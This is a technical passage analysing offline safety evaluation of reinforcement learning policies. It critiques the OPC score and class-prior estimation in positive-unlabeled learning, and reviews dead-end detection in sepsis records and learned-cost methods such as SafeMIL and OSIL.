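If a safety limit applies to total cost, the evaluator must account for the cost already incurred. For example, a patient who has already received most of the permitted dose can receive little more. Irpan and colleagues outline a method for rewards that accumulate over an episode, which counts an episode as successful if its total return reaches a threshold. Because the Q-function predicts only future reward, the evaluator adds the reward collected so far to each Q-value before comparing pairs. They present this method only as a template and did no experiments with it. The same could be done with costs.

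The Q-function also has to measure safety. A delivery robot's Q-function may combine speed, energy use and collisions, and give high values to fast routes past pedestrians. It could then fail to separate safe episodes from unsafe ones even if the robot drives carefully, or separate them only because dangerous episodes also tend to be slow. An evaluator could train a separate Q-function for violations, but OPC would then score a function that the robot doesn't use to choose its actions.

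Even with a suitable Q-function, a risky action that went well counts as feasible. Suppose drivers in a log sometimes run a red light, and one time in 100 this leads to a crash. The other 99 times, the action gets a positive label, which is correct by the definition because the driver could still avoid a crash. A Q-function that rates running the light above stopping may therefore score almost as well as one that does the opposite, but its policy would crash on about 39% of journeys with 50 red lights. In the theorem, this danger is part of c, which the score leaves out.

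The score also uses only the Q-values of logged actions, whether or not the target policy would take them, so it can miss failures caused by actions outside the log. Suppose the three-step task had a third action that always causes failure, and the behaviour policy never took it. A Q-function could rank the right action above the wrong one everywhere and the third action above both. Its policy would fail in every episode but still get the maximum OPC score of 0.2. Irpan and colleagues say their assumption is reasonable for a broad log, such as one from a sufficiently random policy, which is easier to arrange for a grasping robot than for a car.

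Finally, many policies have no Q-function, such as those of robots that learn by imitating demonstrations and controllers that consist of hand-written rules. OPC also only covers policies that always take the action with the highest Q-value, which excludes the target policy in the three-step task because it picks the wrong action 5% of the time. An evaluator could use FQE to fit a Q-function to any of these policies, but if that Q-function is accurate, its values at the starting states already give the violation rate, which is more useful than OPC's score.

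### Later work

A literature search found no study that used OPC to assess a policy's safety, and no independent replication of the grasping experiments. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, but according to the meta-review, the reviewers' main concern was how restrictive the problem setting was. The restrictive setting may partly explain why others haven't adopted the method.

Later studies provide some indirect evidence. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that the temporal-difference error and the Q-values from training were poor guides for choosing healthcare policies, and notes that Irpan and colleagues found the same. This supports their criticism of the competing metrics but doesn't test OPC. *Probabilistic Offline Policy Ranking with Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2023) compared its own ranking method with FQE and several other estimators, but not with OPC.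 The most closely related work on safety may be *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025), which discusses positive-unlabeled learning in connection with safe reinforcement learning, but it presents a way to train policies and doesn't score finished ones.

The problem that OPC was meant to solve is still open in robotics. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), a report on a competition for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, says that nobody can yet reliably identify the best saved version of a policy without running it. Each team could try its policies on the real robot only a few times a day.

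In *RoboFQE*, Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) discuss OPC as an earlier way to rank grasping policies, but adapt FQE to camera images instead. They point out that an estimate of the return, unlike an OPC score, can also show whether a policy reaches a minimum acceptable level.

The offline reinforcement learning library d3rlpy includes SoftOPC as an evaluation metric. Users set the return threshold above which an episode counts as successful, but they cannot set the class prior, which is in effect fixed at 1. The metric can mislead as a measure of safety because the threshold applies to the return and not to a separate cost, so an episode with a collision can count as a success. It can also mislead because it uses the training data unless the user supplies other episodes, and a Q-function may separate successes from failures in that data simply because it has memorised them.

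## The class prior: what it does and whether it can be known

Computing an OPC score requires a value for the class prior p(y=1), the share of state-action pairs that are feasible. Irpan and colleagues set the prior to 1 in their main experiments, although one in five pairs in the three-step log is catastrophic. Their choice helps the score rank policies but prevents it from estimating error. Estimating the error requires the log's true prior, which is hard to learn from a log that labels only successes.

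### Three shares that are easy to confuse

| Share | Three-step task |
|---|---|
| Feasible pairs among all logged pairs | 244/305 = 0.80 |
| Labelled pairs among all logged pairs | 192/305 = 0.63 |
| Feasible pairs among those an optimal policy would produce | 1 |

The evaluator can measure only the labelled share, which is a lower bound on the feasible share because every labelled pair is feasible. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2020) call the ratio of the labelled share to the feasible share the label frequency. Here it is 0.63/0.80 = 0.79, so 79% of the feasible pairs have a label. The labelled share is higher than the log's success rate of 51.2% because failed episodes end early and contribute fewer pairs.

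### The argument for a prior of 1

In the theorem, ε covers only states that the policy reaches without an earlier mistake. Irpan and colleagues treat reaching a state this way as equivalent to following an optimal policy. An optimal policy takes only feasible actions when it can, so they conclude that the prior should be 1 in every task, however many failures the log contains.

The premise about the states is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because ε concerns the target policy's actions in those states. In the three-step task, 95% of those actions are right, so their class prior is 0.95. An evaluator who knew this prior would already know ε, which is 1 − 0.95 = 5%.

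The PU identity also requires all its terms to describe the same population. If a population contains only feasible pairs, its prior is 1 and its false-positive risk is 0 for any classifier. Irpan and colleagues combine the optimal policy's prior with averages from a log that contains catastrophic pairs, so the result isn't the false-positive risk of either population.

Their other argument is practical. If the prior is below the log's labelled share, accepting any pair, labelled or not, lowers the OPC score. The best threshold then accepts nothing, and every Q-function scores 0. Avoiding this for every log requires a prior at least as high as the largest possible labelled share, which is 1 if an optimal policy always succeeds.

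The paper states this condition in terms of the behaviour policy's success rate, which equals the labelled share only if successful and failed episodes have the same average length. In the three-step log, a prior of 0.55 is above the success rate of 0.512, but every Q-function scores 0 because the prior is below the labelled share of 0.63.

An optimal policy may also fail because an episode starts in a hopeless state. Irpan and colleagues set such starts aside, since no choice of action could change the outcome. Their claim that this is the only way an optimal policy can fail is true only without randomness, since even the best driver can crash on an icy road.

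They tested the choice of prior on their binary tree, using 21 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. One version of the tree had a single successful endpoint, and the other had a single failing endpoint. In both, the rank correlation between the scores and the policies' true success rates rose steadily with the prior and was highest at 1.

The version with one success is more informative. If the tree has six moves from top to bottom, about 4% of its logged pairs are feasible, so the best prior for ranking was very far from the log's true prior. In the version with one failure, about 99% of the pairs are feasible, and the experiment can hardly distinguish the true prior from 1. The environment was deterministic in both versions.

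### Why the true prior can't rank policies

If an evaluator enters the three-step log's true prior of 0.8, a Q-function that gives all right actions one high value and all wrong actions one low value scores 0.8 − 244/305 = 0. A Q-function with the reverse ranking also scores 0, because its best threshold accepts nothing. With a prior of 1, the two scored 0.2 and 0 in the last section.

The reason is easiest to see if the labelled pairs are a random sample of the feasible ones. Let q be the log's true prior and p the prior that the evaluator enters. Let A₊ be the share of feasible pairs that the Q-function accepts, and A₋ the share of catastrophic pairs that it accepts. The OPC score at a given threshold is then

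p × A₊ − [q × A₊ + (1 − q) × A₋] = (p − q) × A₊ − (1 − q) × A₋

With p = q, only the penalty for accepting catastrophic pairs remains. A threshold that accepts nothing avoids this penalty, so every Q-function scores exactly 0 once its threshold is optimised. With p = 1, the score becomes (1 − q) × (A₊ − A₋), which gives equal weight to accepting feasible pairs and rejecting catastrophic ones. The maximum is 1 − q, or 0.2 here.

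So the prior of 1 acts as a setting that balances two kinds of error, and the theorem isn't needed to justify it. It also brings back the errors that Irpan and colleagues wanted to leave out, since a Q-function's score now drops when it rejects a feasible action.

The tradeoff is that the score no longer measures danger, which is why the best score on this log implied a negative error rate. To estimate the false-positive risk, an evaluator has to fix the threshold in advance and use the true class prior.

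### What a wrong prior does to a violation rate

The classifier from the last section that accepts every right action and the 25 wrong ones at step 1 has a false-positive risk of 8.2% on the log. If we treat this as an estimate of ε, as Irpan and colleagues' assumption suggests, the theorem limits the violation rate to at most three times that amount. The table shows how the result depends on the prior.

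| Prior entered | Estimated false-positive risk | Limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 (labelled share) | 25.2% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 13.2% | 40% |
| 0.80 (true) | 8.2% | 25% |
| 0.82 | 6.2% | 19% |
| 0.85 | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 | −11.8% | −35% |

If the operator allows violations in 20% of episodes, entering a prior of 0.82 instead of 0.80 changes the result from rejection to acceptance. Overestimating the prior is the dangerous error, because the evaluator then counts accepted catastrophic pairs as feasible.

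The evaluator needs a much more accurate prior for long tasks. If a classifier accepts all the labelled pairs, an error of 0.01 in the prior changes the estimated limit by one percentage point per step, or 3 points over three steps and 50 points over fifty. To keep the change below one percentage point over fifty steps, the evaluator would have to know the prior to within 0.0002.

A simple data-handling mistake can have a similar effect. Removing the 192 labelled pairs from the log leaves 113, of which only 52 are feasible, so the prior for the remaining pairs is 0.46. An evaluator who averages the classifier's decisions over these 113 pairs but still enters 0.8 as the prior gets a false-positive risk of −12%. OPC avoids this because its second average includes every pair in the log.

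*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that comparisons of PU methods had overlooked this difference. It compared 17 methods on image and tabular data. Putting the labelled examples back among the unlabelled ones raised one early method's accuracy on an image task from 80.2% to 85.9%.

They also describe a ranking measure that needs no prior. It is the probability that a random labelled example scores higher than a random unlabelled one, counting ties as half. If the labelled examples are a random sample of the positives, this measure ranks classifiers in the same order, on average, as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

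That would remove the need to choose a prior for ranking, but the measure still compares pairs from different states. It gives 0.72 to Q-function A from the last section, which always succeeded, and 0.80 to Q-function B, which always failed. Like OPC, it therefore ranks the policy that always fails higher.

### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose a log contains 1,000 grasps, each recorded as one camera image. In 800 images the grip looks good, and in 200 it looks bad. The robot went on to succeed after 500 of the grasps, all of which looked good. The evaluator assumes that these 500 are a random sample of the feasible grasps. Here are two explanations:

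- All 800 good-looking grips were feasible. The prior is 0.8, and 62.5% of the feasible grips earned a label.
- A quarter of the good-looking grips were loose in a way that the camera couldn't show, and the robot was certain to drop the object. The prior is 0.6, and 83% of the feasible grips earned a label.

Both explanations predict the same images with the same labels, so collecting more data of this kind won't help distinguish them. Bekker and Davis make the general point that labels may be missing either because few examples are positive or because few positive examples get labels.

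The same construction works for any log. If P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of feasible and catastrophic pairs and the prior is α, the distribution of all pairs is αP₊ + (1 − α)P₋. We can move a portion γ of the feasible pairs into the catastrophic class and write

αP₊ + (1 − α)P₋ = (α − γ)P₊ + (1 − α + γ)P₋′

where P₋′ is the mixture of P₋ and the pairs that moved. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, point out that both versions are valid, because the evaluator never observes the negative distribution. In the grasping example, α is 0.8 and γ is 0.2.

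The usual way to choose between the explanations is to assume irreducibility, meaning that the catastrophic distribution isn't a mixture containing the feasible distribution. The second explanation violates this assumption because half of its catastrophic grips look exactly like feasible ones. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) justifies a closely related assumption on the grounds that it separates the two classes as far as possible.

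That convention is sensible for many classification problems but optimistic for safety, because irreducibility selects the largest prior that the data allow, and so the smallest number of catastrophic pairs. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the error when the assumption is false. If the true prior is α and a share β of the catastrophic distribution matches the feasible one, the estimate converges to α + (1 − α)β. If the second explanation is true, the limit is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

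They also note that an evaluator can't check the assumption without negative examples. As a remedy, they find a small region where almost all the examples appear to be positive and count everything in it as positive. In one illustration, this reduced the error from 0.2 to 0.01. The remedy can't improve the grasping estimate, because the grip has the same one-in-four chance of being loose in every good-looking image.

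Irreducibility is easier to defend if the log records the complete state. Feasibility depends only on the state and action, so a fully described pair can't be feasible in one case and catastrophic in another. An evaluator should therefore check what the sensors miss. The assumption is more plausible for a board game than for a robot that has no sensor to detect a loose grip.

Unreported harm also raises the estimate. Suppose 5% of the pairs labelled feasible are really catastrophic because nobody recorded the resulting violations. Even if the two classes are otherwise perfectly separate, a method that treats the labels as correct would estimate a true prior of 0.80 as 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. Jain and colleagues deal with this by modelling the labelled sample as a mixture too and estimating both proportions, which requires the further assumption that the positive distribution doesn't contain the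 negative one.

### Estimating the prior from the clearest positives

Given irreducibility, the evaluator can look for a group of pairs that contains no catastrophic ones. If the group includes half of the feasible pairs and 40% of all pairs, the prior must be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Garg and colleagues' method, Best Bin Estimation, finds such a group as follows:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data to distinguish labelled examples from unlabelled ones.
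2. Use it to score the remaining examples.
3. For each possible threshold, divide the share of unlabelled examples above it by the share of labelled examples above it.
4. Choose the threshold with the lowest upper confidence limit on this ratio, and report the ratio there as the prior.

The confidence limit is necessary because a very high threshold leaves only a few examples, whose ratio could be low by chance. The classifier only has to score a reasonably large group of positive examples above nearly all the negative ones, so its scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

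If the top group includes some negative examples, the estimate is too high. Suppose the group contains half the feasible pairs and 5% of the catastrophic ones. The ratio is then (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05)/0.5 = 0.82 instead of the true 0.8, which is enough to change the rejection in the earlier table to an acceptance. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) reports that simpler methods that match the two distributions directly also tend to overestimate, and describes a penalty that corrects this.

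Garg and colleagues prove that the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With 192 labelled and 305 unlabelled examples and half the positives in the top group, their confidence formula gives a margin of about ±0.31 at 90% confidence. Reducing it to ±0.01 would take about 240,000 examples of each kind. The formula assumes the examples are independent, but pairs from the same episode are not, so reaching that margin with logged trajectories would probably take more.

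### Successful episodes are a biased sample

Most PU methods assume that every positive example has the same chance of getting a label. Bekker and Davis call this "selected completely at random". Trajectories break this assumption because a feasible action earns a label only if the rest of the episode also succeeds.

| Step | Right actions | With a label | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 64 | 64% |
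| 2 | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 100% |

After a right action at step 1, the behaviour policy must make two more right choices, which it does with probability 0.8² = 64%. After a right action at step 3, success is certain. A feasible pair's chance of getting a label, its propensity score, is therefore the probability that the behaviour policy goes on to succeed after it, which is the behaviour policy's Q-value for success.

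This bias makes Best Bin Estimation fail on the three-step log, even with unlimited data. Right actions at step 3 always have labels, so a good classifier will rank them highest. They make up 64/305 of all pairs and 64/192 of labelled pairs. The ratio of these fractions is 0.63, which equals the labelled share of all pairs. That estimate implies that all 113 unlabelled pairs are catastrophic, but 52 of them are right actions from episodes that failed later. If the evaluator entered 0.63 into OPC, every labelled pair would add exactly 0 and every Q-function would score 0.

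The same thing happens whenever some group of feasible pairs always leads to success and the classifier ranks it highest. In the fifty-step task, a log of 10,000 episodes with one success has 50 labelled pairs among about 50,000. The estimate would be about 0.001, although the true prior is 0.8. Such a low estimate makes policies look more dangerous than they are, which is the opposite of the error that hidden catastrophic pairs cause.

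The bias affects OPC even when the prior is correct. With a prior of 0.8, a Q-function that gives high values only to the right actions at steps 2 and 3 scores 0.06, while one that gives all right actions the same high value scores 0. The labelled pairs over-represent the later steps, so a Q-function scores higher if it gives lower values to right actions at step 1.

The labels may also under-represent narrow escapes. A car skidding towards a barrier may be recoverable, but few drivers would recover it, so such pairs rarely get labels. Bekker and Davis describe a general form of this pattern, in which positive examples are less likely to be labelled if they resemble negative ones. Suppose 90% of pairs are feasible, and a classifier accepts 95% of the labelled pairs, 85% of all feasible pairs and half the catastrophic ones. It then accepts 81.5% of all pairs, and its true false-positive risk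 is 5%. The formula gives 81.5% − 0.9 × 95% = −4%, so the labelling bias makes it underestimate the risk even with the correct prior.

### Correcting for the bias

If the evaluator knows the propensity scores, dividing by them removes the bias. Each labelled pair at step 1 counts as 1/0.64 pairs, each at step 2 as 1/0.8 and each at step 3 as one:

64/0.64 + 64/0.8 + 64/1 = 100 + 80 + 64 = 244

This recovers the number of feasible pairs, which gives the true prior of 0.8. *PUe* (2026) uses normalised weights of this kind to train classifiers on biased positive examples.

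The remaining problem is to learn the propensities. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) gives the relation between the quantities involved:

P(label | pair) = propensity × P(feasible | pair)

The data provide only the left-hand side. If 10% of episodes that pass through similar-looking situations succeed, the situations may all be feasible but difficult, or 10% may be easy and the rest infeasible.

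The evaluator can separate the two factors in the three-step log by counting, because each state and action recurs many times. Any pair that has ever led to success must be feasible, so at least 244 pairs are feasible. The wrong actions failed in all 61 attempts, which is good evidence that they are catastrophic, although they might very occasionally succeed. A robot's camera images almost never repeat exactly, so the evaluator needs a model to decide which situations count as the same.

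Even known propensities are difficult to use in long tasks. In the fifty-step task, a right action at step 1 gets a label with probability 0.8⁴⁹, so each labelled pair from that step would count as about 56,000 pairs. This weighting reintroduces the curse of horizon, even though OPC was meant to avoid importance sampling.

### The share of catastrophic actions under the target policy

An evaluator could also estimate the target policy's own prior, which is 0.95 in the three-step task and gives ε directly. The evaluator can do this without running the policy, by pairing each logged state with the action the target policy would choose there and treating the pairs as a new unlabelled sample.

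*Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) presents a method for a similar problem in medicine, where a disease may be rarer in the original records than in the population a doctor now faces. The method needs labelled positives, an unlabelled sample from each population, and the original population's class prior. It compares the samples using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are.

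A version with a single feature shows the idea. Right actions make up 100% of the labelled pairs, 80% of the logged pairs and 95% of the target policy's pairs. The target policy is therefore a quarter as far from the labelled pairs as the log is (5 points instead of 20), so it should have a quarter as many catastrophic pairs:

ε = (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.8) = 5%

This is the target policy's true error rate. The method seems to use PU data for safety more directly than OPC does, because it estimates the policy's mistakes instead of scoring its Q-function. It also works for policies that have no Q-function.

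The estimate is proportional to the log's assumed share of catastrophic pairs. An evaluator who enters a prior of 0.9 for the log instead of 0.8 gets an ε of 2.5%. The method also assumes that feasible pairs have the same distribution in both populations, and that catastrophic pairs do too. Both assumptions hold in the three-step task because each policy's error rate is the same at every step. They would fail for a target policy that makes a new kind of mistake, such as driving through the school crossing at 40 km/h when the log contains only slower drives.

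Mielniczuk and colleagues tested the method on images and tables, not on policies. On one image task, where the share of positives rose from 10% to 80%, the average error was 0.02. Errors grew when the original prior was wrong. Small differences in how the positive examples looked did little harm, but large ones made the estimates clearly worse. An error of 0.02 would be good for tracking a disease, but in the theorem it changes the limit by 6 percentage points over three steps and by 100 percentage points over fifty steps.

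Experts could avoid estimating a prior by judging a random sample of the target policy's proposed actions. Suppose a fifty-step policy takes a catastrophic action at 0.1% of steps, chance plays no part, and the logged states are representative. By the theorem, the policy's violation rate is then at most 5%. With 1,000 expert judgements, the estimate of that limit would have a standard error of about five percentage points, and more than a third of such samples would contain no catastrophic action.

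## Where safety labels come from when harm is only partly recorded

Few evaluators can afford to have experts judge thousands of individual actions, and most logs record how each episode ended but not which step caused a failure. OPC labels only the state-action pairs from successful episodes and leaves the rest unlabelled. Several other methods also learn from failed episodes and estimate a risk for each step.

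### Medical dead-ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) searched intensive-care records for dead-ends, which they define as states from which death is certain whatever treatments follow. In a rescue state, recovery is certain if the patient gets the right treatment at every later step.

The only labels they trust are the final outcomes, death or discharge. From these they learn two Q-functions without discounting. Q_D gives a reward of −1 for a transition to death and 0 for everything else. Q_R gives +1 for a transition to recovery and 0 for everything else. Both assume the best possible treatment from the next step on, so −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a:

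−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, and F_D is the probability of immediate death. M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both for now but dies later despite the best care. Suppose a treatment sends 30% of patients into a dead-end, kills nobody immediately, and leaves the rest with a 10% chance of dying later despite the best care. Then −Q_D = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

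Fatemi and colleagues propose that a policy should choose a treatment with probability at most 1 + Q_D(s, a), which is 63% here. This safety standard is weak because a policy may still choose a treatment for 20% of patients when it leads to a dead-end 80% of the time, even if a harmless alternative exists. That policy would lead 16% of all patients to a dead-end through this treatment.

If every hospital stay ends in death or recovery, the lowest probability of death and the highest probability of recovery add up to 1, so the two Q-functions measure the same thing. Training them separately and raising an alarm only when both agree can remove some random errors, but both learn from the same records and would share any error caused by missing information.

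Catastrophic pairs are closely related to dead-ends. If success means survival, a pair is catastrophic in Irpan and colleagues' sense exactly when Q_D = −1. They count every other pair as feasible, however risky, whereas Q_D distinguishes degrees of risk. Staying at home and turning onto the icy road are both feasible, but the best driver survives the icy road only one time in a hundred, so −Q_D for that turn is 0.99. Q_D also rates individual treatments, while OPC gives one score to a whole Q-function.

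However, −Q_D measures risk under the best policy, not the target policy. After a right action at step 1 of the three-step task, −Q_D is 0 because the best policy never fails, but the target policy would fail 9.75% of the time. To estimate the target policy's risk, an evaluator can give death a cost of 1 and run FQE with the target policy's own actions.

### What the sepsis records showed

Fatemi and colleagues used records from the MIMIC-III database of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The records covered 44 measurements in four-hour windows. Each of the 25 possible treatments combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

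A treatment got a red flag if both networks put the risk of death at 25% or more. For a patient's state, the rule used the median over all 25 treatments. These are the results for the 2,942 held-out patients, with the earlier rows covering only patients whose records went back that far:

| Hours before the record ends | Treatment flagged: died / survived | State flagged: died / survived |
|---|---|---|
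| 48 | 2.7% / 0.7% | 2.7% / 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% / 0.6% | 10.6% / 0.1% |
| 4 | 20.1% / 0.5% | 22.0% / 0.3% |

Most patients with a state flag died. Four hours before the end of the trajectory, the flags picked out about 62 patients who died and eight who survived. But they missed 78% of the deaths, so a patient without a flag was not necessarily safe.

Nobody can observe what another treatment would have done, so it is much harder to establish whether the flagged patients had really reached a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues interpret the 12.2% figure as the share of treatments that were detrimental 24 hours before death. State flags were almost as common at that point, which suggests many of these patients were so ill that most other treatments looked equally bad.

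The study defines death as the last recorded point for a patient who died, which may be when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. A network could therefore learn to identify patients whose doctors had given up hope, some of whom might have lived.

The estimated risks aren't calibrated probabilities either. Because deaths were few, each training batch combined 62 ordinary transitions with two extra transitions to death. If an average stay lasted 13 windows, the ordinary transitions would include about half a death per batch, so deaths would be about five times as common in training as in the data. This tends to raise the estimates, so an evaluator shouldn't read a value of 25% as a one-in-four chance of dying.

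### Estimating the worst outcomes

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extends the method to estimate a distribution of outcomes for each treatment. It then uses the conditional value at risk over the worst share α of outcomes, and adds a training penalty that limits overestimated values for treatments that rarely or never appear in the log.

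They compared the two versions on 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer database, MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died. The new version gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average. It was also better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, with an area under the curve of 0.79 compared with 0.66 for the original (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The focus on worst outcomes probably explains less of this improvement than the title suggests. Each patient either dies or survives, so if the probability of death is p, the average over the worst share α is p/α, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 0.1, a 3% risk becomes 30%, and every risk of 10% or more becomes 100%. If the distribution were exact, taking this average would therefore have the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold. A lower threshold would produce earlier warnings for all patients, and in the experiment survivors were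 also flagged earlier, by a similar margin.

Rescaling the risks can't separate the two groups any better, so that gain must come from more accurate estimates. When Killian and colleagues added only the training penalty to the original method, the area under the curve rose from 0.66 to 0.77. An evaluator could get most of the benefit from the penalty alone, without estimating a distribution.

### Comparing unsafe trajectories with all trajectories

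Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, trust the record that a trajectory reached an unsafe state. They don't trust any pair to be safe, because a harmless-looking action might still lead to harm. Their classifier therefore compares pairs from unsafe trajectories with pairs from all trajectories. Here y = 1 means unsafe, the opposite of its meaning in OPC. The classifier's ideal output is

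F(s, a) = P(s, a | y=1) × p(y=1) / [P(s, a | y=1) × p(y=1) + P(s, a)]

and the estimated risk follows from it:

p(y=1 | s, a) = F / (1 − F) = p(y=1) × P(s, a | y=1) / P(s, a)

The risk is the base rate multiplied by how over-represented the pair is in unsafe trajectories. Suppose 1% of all pairs come from unsafe trajectories, and a certain manoeuvre is 20 times as common there as overall. Its risk is 20%. If the base rate were 2% and the manoeuvre were still 20 times as common, its risk would be 40%.

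An implementation can easily leave out the base rate. If it trains on equal numbers of pairs from the two sources and doesn't reweight them, the formula returns only the over-representation. An ordinary action that is equally common in both sources then gets F = 0.5 and a risk of 100% instead of 1%.

Zhang and Guo don't describe how to estimate the base rate. If a log records every unsafe ending, the evaluator can find the base rate by counting, which is easier than finding OPC's class prior. In the three-step log, 113 of the 305 pairs come from failed episodes, so the base rate is 37%. Counting fails if some harm went unreported or if an intervention ended the trajectory early.

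It also matters which pairs count as unsafe. Zhang and Guo's definition includes every pair in an unsafe trajectory, but their algorithm stores only the pair at which the cost occurred. These are the resulting risks for a right action at step 1 of the three-step task:

| Method | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Contrastive, all pairs in failed episodes | 36% |
| Contrastive, only the pair with the cost | 0% |
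| Lowest achievable risk (−Q_D) | 0% |
| Target policy's true risk | 9.75% |

The 36% is the behaviour policy's failure rate after a right action at step 1, so this version makes a careful target policy look more dangerous than it is. Storing only the final pair can miss the action that caused the failure. When the robot grips a cup badly at step 6 and drops it at step 18, the stored example is the harmless action at step 18.

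Zhang and Guo tested their method on four simulated robots, counting a fall as a violation. It reached high returns with few falls, roughly matching a method that learns a model of the environment and easily beating two that don't. This shows that the predicted risk is useful in training, but they didn't compare it with the actual risk. The robots also kept collecting new data, whereas a log is fixed. But the algorithm stopped an episode whenever the predicted risk exceeded 90%, so a false alarm could end the episode before the robot collected the data that would have shown the alarm was false.

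### Inferring a cost from trajectories marked as bad

Sometimes people can identify bad trajectories but can't assign a cost to each step. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) start with a few trajectories marked as non-preferred, such as drives that ended in an accident, and a larger unlabelled set of safe and unsafe ones. They assume the marks on whole trajectories are correct and learn a cost between 0 and 1 for each step.

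SafeMIL uses multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of examples called bags. It compares a bag of K non-preferred trajectories with a bag of K trajectories drawn at random from the unlabelled set. If a share α of the unlabelled set is safe, the probability that the random bag contains at least one safe trajectory is 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. With α = 10%, this probability is 10% for a single trajectory and 99.9% for a bag of 64. The model adds up the predicted costs in each trajectory and averages the totals over the bag. Training pushes the non-preferred bag's average above the random bag's.

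The proof that this is the right order assumes that all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs. Without that assumption, a bag with one perfectly safe trajectory (true cost 0) and one with a true cost of 30 would have a higher average cost than a non-preferred bag with costs of 10 and 12.

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks, each with 50 non-preferred and 200 unlabelled trajectories. They used the learned cost to train a policy that mainly imitates the low-cost trajectories. They report that its median safety performance was 3.7 times better than that of the best alternative, although another method was safer on one navigation task. The problem was easier than usual because the trajectories came only from the top and bottom quarters of the cost range.

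*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) removes that restriction and lets the unlabelled trajectories have any cost. It compares short segments, five steps long in the main tests, and trains the model to give a higher total cost to the non-preferred one. It also trains the model to give nearby steps in a trajectory similar internal representations. It then uses the learned cost to train a cost Q-function, with the policy's own next action in the regression target, as in FQE.

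Because the simulator provides true costs, policies trained with them could be compared directly with policies trained with the learned cost. The two performed almost the same on three tasks where robots had to stay below a speed limit. On one of the three navigation tasks, true costs gave a better policy. On the other two, the learned cost produced low-cost policies that earned less reward.

The researchers also compared predicted and true total costs for the unlabelled trajectories. The predictions recovered the true totals on three of the six tasks, but only partly on the others. One of the weaker results was for a simulated swimmer, whose non-preferred trajectories had an average cost only 1.4 times that of the unlabelled ones. For the walking robot, where the predictions worked well, the ratio was 4.9. These checks are encouraging, but they don't show how accurately the learned cost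 would predict the total for a new policy that departs from the logged behaviour.

One test simulated wrong labels by replacing some of the non-preferred trajectories in a navigation task with random unlabelled ones. Performance declined as the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 50%, though OSIL still beat the other methods at 20%. Random mistakes like these mostly make the two sets harder to tell apart. A systematic mistake could be worse, for example if people marked collisions but never near misses. In another test, the non-preferred set consisted of trajectories with high cost and low reward, and no method learned a safe policy.

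SafeMIL and OSIL learn only from comparisons, which is a problem for an evaluator with a fixed cost limit. Adding 0.1 to the estimated cost of every step leaves every comparison between segments of equal length unchanged, but raises the estimated cost of a 100-step episode by 10. The learned cost may therefore be good enough to rank policies, but to check a limit of 25 per episode, the evaluator would also need some trajectories with known costs.

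### Starting from safe demonstrations

PU constraint learning instead relies on labels of safe behaviour. The evaluator starts with demonstrations they believe to be safe, treats all the state-action pairs in them as allowed, and treats pairs from other trajectories as unlabelled. The method uses both sets to learn a constraint, a function that separates allowed pairs from forbidden ones. The unlabelled pairs can come from a policy that maximises reward in a simulator without regard for safety. If that policy finds a high-reward shortcut that the demonstrators never took, they may have avoided it because of a safety rule.

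This approach can flag a danger that has never caused a recorded accident. If the unlabelled pairs include the target policy's choices, driving past the school at 40 km/h would stand out because every demonstrator slowed to 20 km/h. A cost function that SafeMIL learned from marked collisions might not detect it. But experts also avoid some safe actions out of habit or because the actions are slow, and the classifier may wrongly classify those as unsafe. It may also classify running a red light as safe if the demonstrators sometimes did so without crashing. As in the grasping example, labelled and unlabelled pairs alone may not be enough to determine how many of the unlabelled pairs are safe.

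### How a labelling error reaches the final estimate

An evaluator can use a learned cost in any estimator that needs a cost for each step, but none of these estimators can detect errors in it. Even if the estimator is otherwise perfect, its result is off by the learned cost minus the true cost, summed over the steps the target policy would take. An average error of 0.01 per step becomes 0.5 over a 50-step episode. A doubly robust estimate doesn't remove this error, because it corrects the Q-function using the same faulty costs.

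Importance weights can make a single labeling mistake change the estimate drastically. In the missing-hazard example, if the log contains one fatal action and the classifier misses it, the ordinary estimate of the violation rate falls from 100% to 0%.

Rare violations cause trouble even for a classifier that sounds accurate. Suppose 1% of episodes contain a violation, and the classifier has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which means it flags 95% of the violations and clears 95% of the safe episodes. In 10,000 episodes:

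| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
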